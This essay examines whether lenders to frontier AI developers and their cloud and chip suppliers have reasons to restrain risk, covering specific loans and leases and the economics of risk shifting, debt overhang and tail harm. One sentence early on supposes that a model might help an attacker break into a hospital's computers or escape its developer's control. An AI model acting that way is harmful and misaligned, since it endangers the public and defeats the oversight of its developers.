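# Lenders and debt financing as a check on frontier AI developers' risk

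## Who lends for AI computing, and against what

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which has been part of the rocket company SpaceX since February 2026. They use enormous numbers of specialised chips, and borrowed money now pays for many of those chips and for the buildings that house them. The developers owe some of this money themselves, but cloud companies, which rent computing to developers, owe much more, as do companies that exist only to own chips or buildings and lease them out.

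A lender to an AI developer gets back only the loan plus interest, even if the developer becomes the most valuable company in the world, but may lose most of the loan if the developer fails. Lenders therefore tend to prefer careful borrowers to bold ones, and they can write that preference into the loan contract. Whether they can make AI companies safer depends on who has lent to whom, what the lenders can seize, and who has promised to pay if the developer does not.

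### The vocabulary of a loan

A lender, or creditor, is anyone a company owes a fixed sum. Lenders include banks, bondholders, insurers and private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies. Equity means ownership shares. Shareholders receive whatever is left after the company has paid its lenders, which may be nothing or a great deal.

A lender has few rights over a company that pays on time, and most of those rights come from the loan agreement. A covenant is a promise in that agreement to do or not do something while the loan is outstanding. SpaceX, for example, has promised its banks to keep its debt below a set multiple of its yearly earnings. An event of default is an event listed in the agreement, such as a missed payment or a broken covenant, that lets lenders demand immediate repayment or seize collateral. Collateral is property that lenders may take and sell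 if the borrower does not repay. In AI computing, it is usually chips and the contracts under which customers pay to use them.

A lender with recourse can claim on the borrower's parent company as well as on the collateral. Recourse matters most when the borrower is a separate financing company (also called a special-purpose vehicle), created to hold particular assets and the debt secured on them. Such a company normally has no other business, so its lenders can see exactly which payments and machines they are relying on.

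### Failing to repay and harming outsiders

For a lender, "risk" means the chance that the borrower will not repay, while for everyone else it means the chance that a developer's conduct or models will harm people who have no contract with it. A model might, for instance, help an attacker break into a hospital's computers or, in the extreme case, escape the developer's control.

A developer's risk of defaulting on its debts differs from its risk of harming the public, and either can happen without the other. A developer that loses its customers to a cheaper rival may default on everything it owes and harm only its investors, suppliers and staff. One that skimps on testing and sells a dangerous model widely may still pay its lenders on time, at least until something goes wrong. Harm to the public can make default more likely if it leads to lawsuits, lost customers or a government order to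 stop selling. But reducing one risk can also increase the other. Holding a model back for six months of testing may protect the public while cutting the revenue that lenders expect to be repaid from, so a lender who considered only repayment would see the delay as bad news.

Evidence that lenders restrain a borrower does not by itself show that they protect anyone else. It matters what each lender relies on for repayment, and that varies greatly depending on which entity owes the debt.

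### What the developers owe in their own names

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has borrowed little through ordinary bank loans. In 2025 it obtained a revolving credit facility, which lets it borrow up to a limit, repay and borrow again. SiliconANGLE (2025) named seven banks behind it, including Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan. The limit was $2.5 billion over five years, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Seeks Billions of Dollars in New Credit Amid IPO Preparations*, which also relayed a July 2026 report that the company wanted billions more. By September, Bloomberg was reporting that Anthropic was about to raise the limit to $15 billion, according to AInauten's *Anthropic Finalizing $15 Billion Pre-IPO Credit Facility*. The company may owe far less than the limit.

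Amazon has a separate facility for Anthropic. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), based on Amazon's quarterly report, it had $15.0 billion left to draw in July 2026. Anthropic can draw on it as Amazon delivers computing capacity, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a commentary that pieces together Anthropic's finances from other companies' filings. For draws before a stock-market listing, Amazon receives convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. For draws after a listing, it receives shares. Amazon put $8.0 billion into earlier convertible notes between 2023 and 2025, and by the spring of 2026 those were turning into non-voting shares.

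Convertible notes count as debt in a company's accounts, but unlike ordinary lenders, their holders gain when the share price rises. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's prospectus, attributes a loss of about $80 billion in Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 to the rising value of such notes as its share price climbed. Holders of these notes therefore have much the same reason as shareholders to want Anthropic to take risks.

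The banks have little leverage over Anthropic, because it can do without their loan and so has little need to accept awkward conditions. Mowshowitz puts its money on hand at $131 billion, nearly nine times the enlarged credit line.

Anthropic's largest obligations are commitments to pay for future computing services. Its amended prospectus showed $895.4 billion of these commitments, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Most of the suppliers are not lenders to Anthropic, but a supplier can borrow against such a commitment, and much of the debt behind AI computing begins that way.

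A customer's promise to pay for computing is weaker security if the customer can easily cancel. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in total. Either company can end the arrangement on 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). A cautious lender would therefore count on only about three months of payments, or $3.75 billion. A take-or-pay contract is worth far more as security, because the customer must pay for the capacity made available to it even if it doesn't use it.

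OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, arranged a $4 billion revolving credit facility in 2024, and SiliconANGLE noted that several of the banks behind it also backed Anthropic's credit facility. That is small compared with OpenAI's total costs in 2025, which were $34 billion, according to audited accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and Cape Fear Advisors summarised. The accounts also show that about half of that money went to Microsoft, an OpenAI investor that also supplies some of its computing. Any debt used to finance that computing is mostly on the suppliers' books.

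Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, SpaceX borrows heavily in its own name. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), the amended prospectus for its stock-market listing, the company and its subsidiaries owed $29.1 billion at the end of March 2026 and had committed to another $5.8 billion in minimum lease payments. The largest debt was a $20 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan that the borrower expects to replace with longer-term financing. SpaceX took it out that month to pay off older debts of xAI and the social network X, including xAI notes that carried 12.5% interest. In June it sold $25 billion of bonds due between 2031 and 2056 (SpaceX, 2026). The bridge loan's terms require SpaceX to repay it from certain new borrowings and from the money raised in the listing, so the bonds do not simply add to the March total.

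Neither the bridge loan nor the bonds have any collateral. Lenders rely on SpaceX as a whole, and three subsidiaries, including the one that holds xAI's business, jointly guarantee the bridge loan. Lenders have less reason to watch over AI than they did before the merger, when xAI's lenders depended on xAI for repayment. SpaceX's lenders can expect repayment from rocket launches and subscriptions to Starlink, its satellite internet service, even if its Grok models earn nothing. The bridge loan forbids SpaceX to dispose of Starlink, which suggests that the lenders are counting on Starlink's revenue.

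### What the cloud companies owe

CoreWeave rents out computing on Nvidia chips. It buys the chips largely with chip-backed loans, which are secured on the chips and on the customer contracts that pay for their use. These are delayed-draw term loans, so the lenders pay out the money in stages as CoreWeave buys equipment.

*What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) uses CoreWeave's filings to compare two of the company's 2026 loans. In March, CoreWeave arranged $8.5 billion secured on the equipment that serves Meta. The lenders have no recourse to CoreWeave, apart from customary exceptions, so they rely on Meta's contract for repayment. In August, CoreWeave arranged $2.6 billion that covers 70% of the cost of the chips, and it guarantees that loan itself. The Meta loan has the lowest rate of all CoreWeave's term loans, even without a full guarantee from the company.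 Lenders value a rich customer with a binding contract enough to give up their claim on the borrower.

Lenders also want to be repaid quickly. CoreWeave repays the loans it guarantees over about four and a half years, while it assumes in its accounts that the equipment will last six. A lender due to be repaid by the summer of 2031 has a financial interest in how CoreWeave and its customers behave until then, but not in a harm that surfaces in 2035. Borrowing continues at a fast pace. In early December 2026, CoreWeave priced another chip-backed loan, of $4.3 billion, according to *SpaceX signs to rent up to $51.3 billion of GPUs* (Second Order by TKN, 2026).

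Oracle, an older and much larger software company that builds data centres for OpenAI and others, borrows in a more traditional way, by selling ordinary unsecured bonds. It sold $18 billion of them in September 2025 and another $25 billion in February 2026. The bondholders have a claim on Oracle's whole business, including its database business. Oracle also rents data centres from builders who have borrowed against its rent, so a single customer's payments can support both Oracle's debt and the builders' debt. If OpenAI paid late, Oracle would still owe its bondholders and landlords in full.

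### What the separate financing companies owe

Companies little known outside finance hold the largest sums raised for a single developer's computing. In June 2026 the chip designer Broadcom and two investment firms, Apollo and Blackstone, set up a venture, the AI XPV Platform, to pay for chips for frontier developers. Apollo (2026) announced that the venture's first deal was worth $35 billion. The partners hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing through it.

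Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives the fullest account of that first deal in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Investors committed $34.5 billion of debt to a separate financing company, which buys Google's AI chips (known as TPUs) and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lenders pay out in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, so the debt never far exceeds the collateral. Broadcom, which profits when more of these chips go into service, backs $30 billion of the debt. Its liability is capped at $29 billion, according to *Anthropic, the financing before the filing* by Cape Fear Advisors, which attributes the figure to Broadcom's quarterly report. The remaining $4.5 billion has no such backing.

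None of this borrowing appears as Anthropic's debt, because the financing company owns the chips. An outsider reading the filings one at a time could miss the connection. Broadcom named Anthropic in its press release but referred only to "a customer" in its report to the securities regulator. The news site Forkast puts Anthropic's chip-lease debt at $71 billion, including a $36 billion follow-on deal that it describes as preliminary.

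The buildings have a similar arrangement. Epoch AI counted five project companies that have together borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. Each leases its site to Fluidstack, a cloud company, which supplies the space to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying rent. At Lake Mariner, one of the five sites, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease or pay a lump sum towards the project's debt. In return, Google received rights to buy shares in the site's developer, TeraWulf.

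Anthropic announced the building programme in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI concludes that lenders will finance a young company on this scale as long as older and richer companies take on part of the risk, and that a shortage of finance is therefore unlikely to slow the growth of AI computing soon. The same evidence gives less reason to expect lenders to restrain AI developers, because those who committed nearly $50 billion were reassured mostly by the promises of two suppliers that want more chips sold.

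SpaceX instead signed a lease on 1 December 2026 with a company managed by an affiliate of Apollo. The company will buy up to $51.3 billion of chips and related equipment and rent them to SpaceX. Second Order by TKN, a newsletter, set out the terms from SpaceX's filing of 4 December. SpaceX pays 15% of the cost of each batch before the purchase, or about $7.7 billion in all. The other 85%, about $43.6 billion, is financed, and SpaceX repays it with interest over 19 quarters. Once it has paid everything, it can buy the equipment for a nominal sum, which makes the lease very close to a loan. An earlier version, from October, required no payment up front, so the lessor seems to have asked for more protection as the deal grew.

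In an earlier, smaller deal that Apollo (2026) announced in January 2026, its funds led a $3.5 billion financing to help a fund run by the investment firm Valor Equity Partners buy $5.4 billion of chips and related equipment to lease to xAI. According to *VCI Asset Holdings 2*, a summary of the deal by the asset manager State Street Global Advisors, the debt has the first claim on the assets of the separate company that owns the chips. The lenders put up about 65% of the purchase price, so the chips could lose about a third of their value before a sale failed to cover the loan. Valor's chief executive, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board.

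Whether such leases count as a developer's own debt depends partly on accounting. Pau and Weinberg (2026), who saw SpaceX's confidential draft prospectus, reported that SpaceX recorded a chip lease with Valor as $4.5 billion of debt at the end of 2025. Anthropic's lease of Google chips is similar, but the borrowing stays off Anthropic's books.

Meta is financing its data-centre campus in Louisiana through a joint venture, announced in October 2025, in which funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own 80% and Meta owns 20%. A separate financing company sold about $27 billion of bonds to pay for the construction. Meta's initial lease lasts only four years, with options to stay on, while the bonds run for more than two decades. To make up for the short lease, Meta gave a residual value guarantee covering the first 16 years of operation. It promised that if it leaves in that period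 and the property is then worth less than a stated sum, it will cover part of the loss.

| Borrower | Amount | Collateral | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (bank credit line) | Up to $15 billion, as reported in September 2026 | None reported | Anthropic |
| OpenAI (bank credit line) | Up to $4 billion, 2024 | None reported | OpenAI |
| SpaceX (bridge loan, March 2026) | $20 billion, repayable from later fundraising | None | SpaceX and three subsidiaries |
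| SpaceX (bonds, June 2026) | $25 billion | None | SpaceX |
| SpaceX (lease from an Apollo-managed company) | Up to $43.6 billion financed, on $51.3 billion of equipment | The leased chips | SpaceX, which pays 15% up front |
| Valor's chip-owning company | $3.5 billion, on $5.4 billion of equipment | Chips leased to xAI | xAI's rent |
| Chip-owning company that leases to Anthropic | $34.5 billion committed, paid out in stages | Google chips and Anthropic's lease | Broadcom, for up to $29 billion |
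| Five data-centre project companies | $15.2 billion | Buildings and Fluidstack's leases | Google, in part and on conditions |
| CoreWeave (March 2026 loan) | $8.5 billion | Equipment that serves Meta, and Meta's contract | Meta's payments; almost no recourse to CoreWeave |
| CoreWeave (August 2026 loan) | $2.6 billion | Chips, at 70% of their cost | CoreWeave |
| Oracle (two bond sales) | $43 billion | None | Oracle |
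| Meta's Louisiana venture | About $27 billion | The campus and Meta's lease | Meta's rent and residual value guarantee |

The rows can't be added into a meaningful total because some are maximum amounts, others are money already paid out, and the later SpaceX borrowings replace part of the earlier ones. The table also leaves out payments between developers. For instance, Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, so SpaceX's lenders depend to some degree on Claude's sales.

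### One dollar out and back

Suppose an insurer lends a dollar to the company that leases Google chips to Anthropic. The leasing company puts the dollar towards a rack of chips in a data centre, which Anthropic uses to train Claude or answer customers' requests. Anthropic pays rent on the rack with money from its customers or shareholders, and the leasing company uses that rent to repay the insurer with interest. If all goes well, the insurer gets back its dollar with interest, and has no claim on whatever Anthropic made with the chips.

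If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can either take over the lease itself or arrange for someone to buy the racks. In a sale, holders of the $30 billion of senior notes are paid first from the proceeds, and Broadcom covers any shortfall on those notes, up to $29 billion. Holders of the $4.5 billion of junior notes get only what is left after the senior holders have been paid in full.

Losses would fall first on the junior holders, then on Broadcom, and last on the senior holders. The examples here exclude interest and legal costs, and assume that the company has borrowed the full $34.5 billion and repaid none of it. (In practice, repayments will begin before the last chips arrive.) If the racks sell for $32 billion, the senior holders get all of their $30 billion, the junior holders get $2 billion of their $4.5 billion, and Broadcom pays nothing. If the racks sell for $20 billion, the junior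 holders lose everything and Broadcom pays $10 billion. The senior holders lose money only if the racks sell for less than $1 billion or Broadcom cannot pay.

The junior holders therefore lose first, then Broadcom, and the senior holders hardly ever. An insurer with a senior note has far more reason to study Broadcom's finances than Anthropic's. Only the junior notes, 13% of the debt, depend on Anthropic and the chips alone, and their holders charge a higher interest rate for that. Broadcom has by far the largest exposure, up to $29 billion. That is promising in one respect, because a single company with so much at stake has more reason and more means to monitor Anthropic than scattered noteholders would. But Broadcom took on the exposure to sell chips, so its interest is in a customer that pays the rent and orders more chips.

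After a default, a buyer or new tenant would put the racks back into use. They are valuable as collateral because someone else can use them. Seizing them would deprive Anthropic of more than a gigawatt of computing, which is a serious threat to a developer, but the next user might be more careful than Anthropic or less so.

SpaceX's new lease has no outside guarantor between the lessor and the developer. SpaceX has put in the first 15% of the price, so the chips can lose that much of their value before a sale would leave the lessor short. SpaceX must also pay the rent even if the chips are idle, drawing on its other businesses if needed. To end the lease early, it must pay the whole outstanding balance plus compensation to the lessor. Second Order by TKN estimates that the rent will be close to $3.2 billion a quarter once every batch of chips is in place, compared with revenue of $7.56 billion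 in the September quarter for the part of SpaceX that sells AI and computing.

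## When debt makes a borrower more cautious, and when less

Suppose that when an ordinary loan falls due, the borrowing company is worth V and owes its lenders D. The lenders receive the smaller of the two amounts, min(V, D). The owners receive whatever remains, max(V − D, 0), which is nothing if the company is worth less than it owes.

A company that owes 60 and is worth 100 pays its lenders 60 and leaves its owners 40. If it is worth only 45, the lenders take all 45. The owners do not have to cover the missing 15, because the law limits their losses to what they put in. The owners therefore gain from any rise in the company's value above 60, while the lenders bear any fall below it.

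### Why owners gain from uncertainty

The economist Robert Merton used these payoffs to value risky debt in *On the Pricing of Corporate Debt* (Merton, 1974). A call option is the right, but not the duty, to buy something at a fixed price. Shareholders of an indebted company hold something very similar, because when the loan falls due they can pay D and keep a company worth V, or decline and leave it to the lenders. Merton therefore valued the shares as a call option on the whole company. The debt is worth the market value of the company's assets minus the value of that option, as he explained in an interview with Mitchell (2004) in *Model Mind*.

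An option gains value when the price of the underlying asset becomes less predictable, because its holder profits from a large rise and can ignore a large fall. Suppose a company owes 60 and is worth 100 on average. If it is certain to be worth 100, the owners get 40. If it is equally likely to be worth 150 or 50, they get 90 or nothing, which averages 45. If it is equally likely to be worth 200 or nothing, the owners' average rises to 70. The company's average value is the same in all three cases, so the owners' gains come from the lenders, whose average falls from 60 to 55 and then to 30.

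Lenders can charge for this. In Merton's model, the spread (the extra interest a borrower pays above a benchmark rate) on a loan of a given length depends only on how much the company's value fluctuates and how large the debt is relative to that value. But the two sides usually agree on the spread when they sign, and the owners keep making decisions for years afterwards.

### How owners can shift losses to lenders

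Owners can take value from their lenders by switching to a riskier plan after borrowing, which economists call asset substitution. Suppose a company owes 60 and its owners can choose between two plans. Plan A makes the company worth 100 for certain. Plan B makes it worth 190 or nothing, with equal chances. For an AI developer, Plan A might be selling a proven model to existing customers, and Plan B might be staking everything on one enormous training run. The example ignores interest and assumes that everyone cares only about average payoffs.

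| | Company | Lenders | Owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Plan B succeeds | 190 | 60 | 130 |
| Plan B fails | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plan B on average | 95 | 30 | 65 |

The owners choose Plan B, although it is worth 5 less than Plan A. They gain 25 because they take 30 from the lenders and lose the 5 that the worse plan destroys. Jensen and Meckling (1976) give the general condition that owners gain from a wasteful gamble whenever it transfers more from lenders than it destroys.

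The temptation depends on the size of the debt. With a debt of D, owners get 100 − D from Plan A and half of (190 − D) from Plan B, so Plan A is better for them when D is below 10. At a debt of 5, they would get 95 from Plan A and 92.5 from Plan B, because nearly all the money at stake is their own. At the other extreme, Jensen and Meckling imagined an entrepreneur who puts $10,000 into a company and asks lenders for $100 million. They argued that no lender would agree, and compared the entrepreneur to someone playing poker with borrowed money and only a tiny stake to lose.

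Lenders who expect this demand a higher repayment. Suppose the owners want to borrow 50. If lenders trust them to follow Plan A, a promise to repay 50 is enough, and the owners keep the other 50. If lenders expect Plan B, which would repay them only half the time, they demand a promise of 100. That leaves the owners nothing under Plan A, so they do choose Plan B and get 45 on average, 5 less than if lenders had trusted them. Jensen and Meckling concluded that the owners themselves bear the loss caused by their temptation to choose Plan B, and so have reason to accept a restriction that rules it out, as long as the restriction costs less than 5 to write and enforce.

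Debt thus gives lenders a reason to restrain risk and owners a reason to take it. Which of them prevails depends on how much control the lenders have. Lenders with enough control may be more cautious than is good for the company. For example, a Plan C that pays 210 or nothing, worth 105 on average, would beat Plan A by 5, but lenders with a veto would block it because their own average would drop from 60 to 30. Jensen and Meckling mentioned this possibility in a footnote, as a cost. People outside the company might see it as a benefit if whatever ruined the company would also hurt them. But lenders have no financial reason to object to a plan that endangers outsiders without endangering repayment.

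### Covenants, short loans and convertible notes

To forbid Plan B in a covenant, lenders would have to describe in advance every risky thing a company might do. Jensen and Meckling thought complete protection would require terms covering most of the business, and that lenders would more or less have to manage the company themselves. Myers (1976), in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing*, added that nobody outside the company can measure how good a project is, since the estimate comes from the managers. Myers wrote that "no sane lawyer" would draft a clause requiring managers to "abstain from suboptimal decisions".

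Smith and Warner (1979), in *On financial contracting*, found that extensive direct limits on what a company produces or invests in would be expensive, and that bond contracts do not contain them. The contracts instead reduce risk indirectly, by limiting dividends and further borrowing. Money that a company cannot pay out stays available to absorb losses, and a cap on new debt keeps D from growing. In the example above, a cap that kept the debt below 10 would lead the owners to choose Plan A without a clause about which plan to choose.

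This gives little reason to expect detailed safety rules in an ordinary loan to a developer. Lenders who find it too expensive to specify which factories a company may build would probably find it even harder to specify how a developer should test a model, because testing is harder to observe than a factory. Companies with good opportunities to grow also tend to leave limits on dividends and debt out of their debt contracts, to keep their freedom of action (Nash et al., 2003). In Myers's view, companies that do accept covenants choose to because they get cheaper credit in return.

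Short-term loans are another remedy. Suppose the debt of 60 falls due just before the owners choose a plan, and they must borrow the money again. New lenders who can see the plan will ask for a promised repayment of 60 under Plan A but 120 under Plan B. The owners would keep 40 under Plan A and an average of 35 under Plan B, so they choose Plan A. Myers thought frequent renewal was close to ideal in principle because it lets the two sides keep renegotiating, but costly because they must stay in close and constant contact.

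Debt also encourages caution only if lenders can tell a developer's riskier plans from its safer ones. A bank can count a developer's customers, but it knows far less than the developer about how a model will behave after release. The sooner a loan is due, the fewer later harms the lender has to worry about.

Convertible notes address the problem by giving lenders part of the gain. The San Francisco Fed's *The 1997 Nobel Prize in Economics* (1998) describes such a note as an ordinary bond combined with a call option on the company's shares. Suppose the lenders can exchange their 60 of debt for 60% of the company. Under Plan A that stake is worth 60, so they are indifferent to converting, and the owners have 40 either way. If Plan B succeeds, the lenders convert and take 114 of the 190, leaving the owners 76. The owners' average under Plan B is now 38, less than the 40 they get from Plan A,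 so they no longer gain by choosing Plan B.

The economist Richard Green proved a general version of this in 1984. According to *A Dynamic Model of Risk-Shifting Incentives with Convertible Debt* (François, Hübner and Papageorgiou, 2009), he showed that convertible debt removes the problem completely when the company makes a single decision. If the company makes many decisions, terms that worked at the start can stop working. Suppose that after some bad luck its safe plan is worth only 70, and a gamble would make it worth either 130 or nothing, for an average of 65. Under the safe plan, the noteholders are owed 60 and the owners keep 10. If the gamble succeeds, the noteholders convert and the owners keep 52, so gambling gives the owners 26 on average. They therefore choose the gamble, although the same notes would have deterred them earlier.

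Conversion also changes what the lenders want, which matters more for safety. An ordinary lender loses 30 if the company moves from Plan A to Plan B, while a holder of the convertible notes loses only 3. Plan C is a gamble worth more than Plan A. It gives the noteholders 63 on average and the owners 42, so both sides want it. Convertible notes discourage gambles that lower a company's value, but they also lead lenders to support gambles that raise it.

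### What debt does to spending on safety

Debt also affects how much money managers have to spend and who benefits when they spend it.

Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, argued that debt disciplines managers, who like their companies to grow because growth brings them power and pay. Free cash flow is the cash left over once a company has funded every project worth more than it costs. Shareholders want it paid out, but managers are tempted to spend it. Jensen's main example was the American oil industry after the price rises of the 1970s. The ten largest companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion in 1984. They kept exploring for oil at returns too low to justify the cost, and they bought businesses they did not understand, including a retailer and a maker of office equipment. In the mergers that followed, the companies took on much more debt,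 paid out large sums to shareholders and cut exploration.

A company can cut its dividend when it likes, but if it misses an interest payment, its lenders can take it to bankruptcy court. Debt therefore makes a promise to pay out cash believable. Jensen argued that for this to work, the company must pass the borrowed money on to shareholders, since otherwise borrowing gives managers more to spend. He also thought the effect was weaker in fast-growing companies with no spare cash, which already face scrutiny each time they ask investors for money. Developers that borrow to buy AI chips don't pass the money on to shareholders, and most developers have been growing far too fast for the effect to be strong.

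If a developer did reach that stage, debt would leave its managers less money for reckless expansion, but also less for safety work that mainly benefits other people. Managers would still fund a test that prevents an expensive lawsuit, because it is worth more to the company than it costs. Research that protects the public but adds nothing to the company's value counts as waste under Jensen's definition.

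A company at risk of default may forgo even spending that would benefit it, because its owners pay for the improvement while part of the benefit goes to its lenders, whose loan becomes safer. Economists call the resulting loss of useful investment debt overhang. In Myers's simplest case, the company's only asset is an investment opportunity, and its owners will fund it only if the result is worth more than the outlay and the debt together. If the company owes 40 and the owners must spend 50 to create something worth 80, they will refuse, because only 40 would be left for them after the debt is repaid.

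The effect is worse for spending that reduces risk. Suppose a developer owes 60 and has an even chance of a serious accident that would drive customers away. The company will be worth 100 without the accident and 20 with it. Its owners can spend 30 of their own money either on precautions that rule out the accident or on expansion, which would add 80 to the company's value if there is no accident and nothing if there is. Either choice raises the company's average value by 40.

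| Average result, after deducting the outlay | Company | Lenders | Owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend nothing | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Spend 30 on precautions | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| Spend 30 on expansion | 70 | 40 | 30 |

The precautions benefit the lenders by 20 and cost the owners 10, so the owners will not pay for them. They will pay for the expansion, which benefits the company as a whole by as much as the precautions do. Myers found more generally that when an investment lowers a company's risk, more of the investment's value goes to lenders, and owners turn down more good projects. This happens only if there is a real possibility that the company will default. In this example, the owners would pay for the precautions if the company owed less than 40.

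A limit on dividends can lead a company to spend more on safety, even if the clause never mentions safety. If the 30 is already in the company's bank account, owners who are free to take it as a dividend will do so, for the reasons in the table. If a covenant stops them, they can either leave the money in the bank or spend it on precautions. Leaving it there would give them an average of 35, because the lenders would take it after an accident, while precautions would give them 40. Myers considered this a strong argument for such covenants but thought they were only a partial solution, partly because a company in trouble may have no cash left to protect.

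The lenders could also reduce the debt from 60 to 45 on condition that the owners pay for the precautions. The lenders would then receive 45 instead of an average of 40, and the owners would end up with 25 instead of 20. But the lenders would first have to believe the developer's figures for the accident and the precautions. Owners seeking a concession have an incentive to understate what the precautions are worth to them, as Myers observed of investment projects in general, and to check their figures the lenders would have to monitor the company continuously.

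Fixed payment dates also put pressure on a developer to cut testing short. Suppose a developer owes 60 at the end of the year. If it releases its new model now, the model has an 80% chance of being worth 100 and a 20% chance of being worth nothing. Six more months of testing would make the model worth 95 for certain, but the developer would not have the money to pay on time. If the lenders extend the loan, both sides gain, because the lenders will receive 60 instead of an average of 48 and the owners will receive 35 instead of an average of 32. But owners who can't count on an extension may lose the company if they wait, so they release the model now. Jensen valued the threat of default because it forces companies to become more efficient, but in this example it makes the developer release the model without the extra testing.

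### What weakens lenders' reasons to watch

All the restraint described so far depends on lenders having money to lose. Merton told Mitchell that anyone who buys risky debt is both lending money, which earns interest, and guaranteeing the value of the borrower's assets. The lender bears the shortfall if those assets turn out to be worth less than the debt. When someone else provides a strong guarantee, the lender is only lending money, and the debt becomes practically free of risk.

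In the first example, a full guarantee would give lenders 60 under either plan, so they would have no reason to care which one the owners chose. The guarantor would lose an average of 30 under Plan B, so it would now have a reason to prevent that plan. But a guarantor that is also a supplier, like Broadcom in Anthropic's chip lease, may have a stronger reason to allow it. A chipmaker that expected 40 in extra profit from Plan B would still gain an average of 10 after its losses on the guarantee. A customer's binding promise to pay weakens lenders' interest in the borrower much as a guarantee does.

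Governments also give guarantees, and the best-known is deposit insurance. The San Francisco Fed treats it as a put option, the right to sell something at a fixed price. When a bank's assets are worth less than its deposits, the bank in effect sells those assets to the insurer for the full value of the deposits. Depositors "get made whole", as Merton said in a lecture reported by MIT News, and those who are sure of this have no need to ask what the bank does with their money.

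Lenders to an AI company have no such insurance, but they may expect the government to rescue a company whose collapse would do wide damage. If they think there is an even chance that the government would repay them after Plan B failed, they expect 45 on average under Plan B instead of 30, and the plan costs them 15 instead of 30. They then have half as much reason to object to the plan and will charge less interest to a company that follows it. Unlike an official insurer, which can charge a premium and inspect the bank it insures, a government that has promised nothing has collected no premium and may have made no inspections.

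Even lenders who stand to lose may leave the monitoring to others. Suppose it costs 5 to monitor the company closely enough to keep it to Plan A. A single bank that had lent the whole 60 would pay this, since it would save 30. If a hundred investors each held an equal part of the debt, each would save only 0.3, and none would pay 5 for that. They could share the cost, but each would prefer to let the others bear it. A Bank of Israel paper, *The Effects of a Regulatory Intervention in Debt Contracts*, studied an Israeli rule requiring financial covenants in the bonds that institutional investors bought. It assumes that covenants can lower a company's borrowing costs only if creditors are able and willing to check compliance and act on a breach.

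Lenders can also buy protection against default from a third party through credit derivatives. Merton pointed out to Mitchell that a lender who does this has turned risky debt into safe debt. The lender can still enforce the covenants but no longer has much reason to, while the seller of the protection bears the loss and usually has no contract with the borrower.

Finally, a borrower may have so much cash that its lenders are safe whatever it does. If the company in the first example had an extra 80 in cash, it could pay its debt of 60 in full even if Plan B failed, so the lenders would have no reason to monitor it or intervene. The owners would bear every loss themselves and would no longer be tempted to gamble at the lenders' expense. They would prefer Plan A, which would leave them 120, to Plan B, which would leave them 115 on average. The company would still take any gamble that raised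 its own value, including Plan C.

Anthropic looks like such a borrower if one counts only its bank debt. But D should include every payment a company cannot avoid, however its accounts classify it. Anthropic's commitments to buy computing are almost seven times its cash. It can cancel some of them at short notice, as with its SpaceX contract, and expects to pay for the rest from future sales. If those sales fell far short, its owners would face much the same temptations as the owners of a company deep in debt, and its unpaid suppliers might lack the covenants a lender would have asked for.

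## Harm larger than the borrower's assets

A company can cause other people losses far larger than its own assets, which are the most it can lose. A tail harm is a rare harm so large that most of it would fall on people outside the company. Lenders who dislike a borrower's risk-taking may still have almost no financial reason to worry about tail harm, because once the company is ruined, further damage costs them nothing.

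### Why a company that cannot pay takes too little care

People or companies are "judgment proof" if they cannot pay all the damages they owe. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed how this affects their behaviour. Someone who owns $30,000 and might cause $100,000 of harm will treat the accident as a loss of $30,000. An electricity company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of losses and spend too little on running it safely, because the company can lose at most $100 million.

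In Shavell's model, x is the cost of taking care, p(x) is the chance of an accident and L is the harm. The best x for society minimises x + p(x)L. A risk-neutral company whose assets y are smaller than L instead picks the x that minimises x + p(x)y. If y is small enough, the company takes no care.

Debt divides the value of a company's assets between lenders and owners. Suppose a company has assets of 100 and owes 60. Its product has a 1% chance of causing 10,000 in harm, which would wipe the company out, and a precaution costing 5 would remove that chance. The precaution would save society 100 on average, twenty times its cost. It would save the lenders 1% of their 60, or 0.6, and the owners 1% of their 40, or 0.4, so neither group has reason to pay 5 for it.

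A bargain between lenders and owners would not help here, unlike in the earlier example, where the precautions were worth more to the company than they cost. This precaution would save lenders and owners only 1 between them, so they would reject it even if they knew the odds exactly. They would jointly pay for it only if the chance of disaster were above 5%, while society gains from it at any chance above 0.05%, so investors would leave risks between those two levels in place.

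Good collateral reduces the lenders' stake further. If they could recover 40 after the disaster by leasing the company's chips to other companies, they would lose 20 instead of 60, and the precaution would be worth only 0.2 to them. This recovery depends on other companies still being free to use the chips. If a government shut down data centres after an AI disaster, the lenders' stake might return to 0.6, still far below 5.

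The example assumes strict liability, under which a company owes damages whenever it causes harm. Under a negligence rule it owes nothing if it took proper care, and Shavell showed that this gives a company with few assets a stronger incentive to take care. Suppose a company worth 100 faces a 10% chance of a ruinous accident, and a precaution costing 6 would halve that chance. Under strict liability the precaution reduces the company's expected loss by 5, which is less than it costs. Under negligence the precaution frees the company from liability and reduces its expected loss by 10, so it is worth taking. But if the chance of disaster is only 1%, no precaution can reduce the company's expected loss by more than 1 under either rule.

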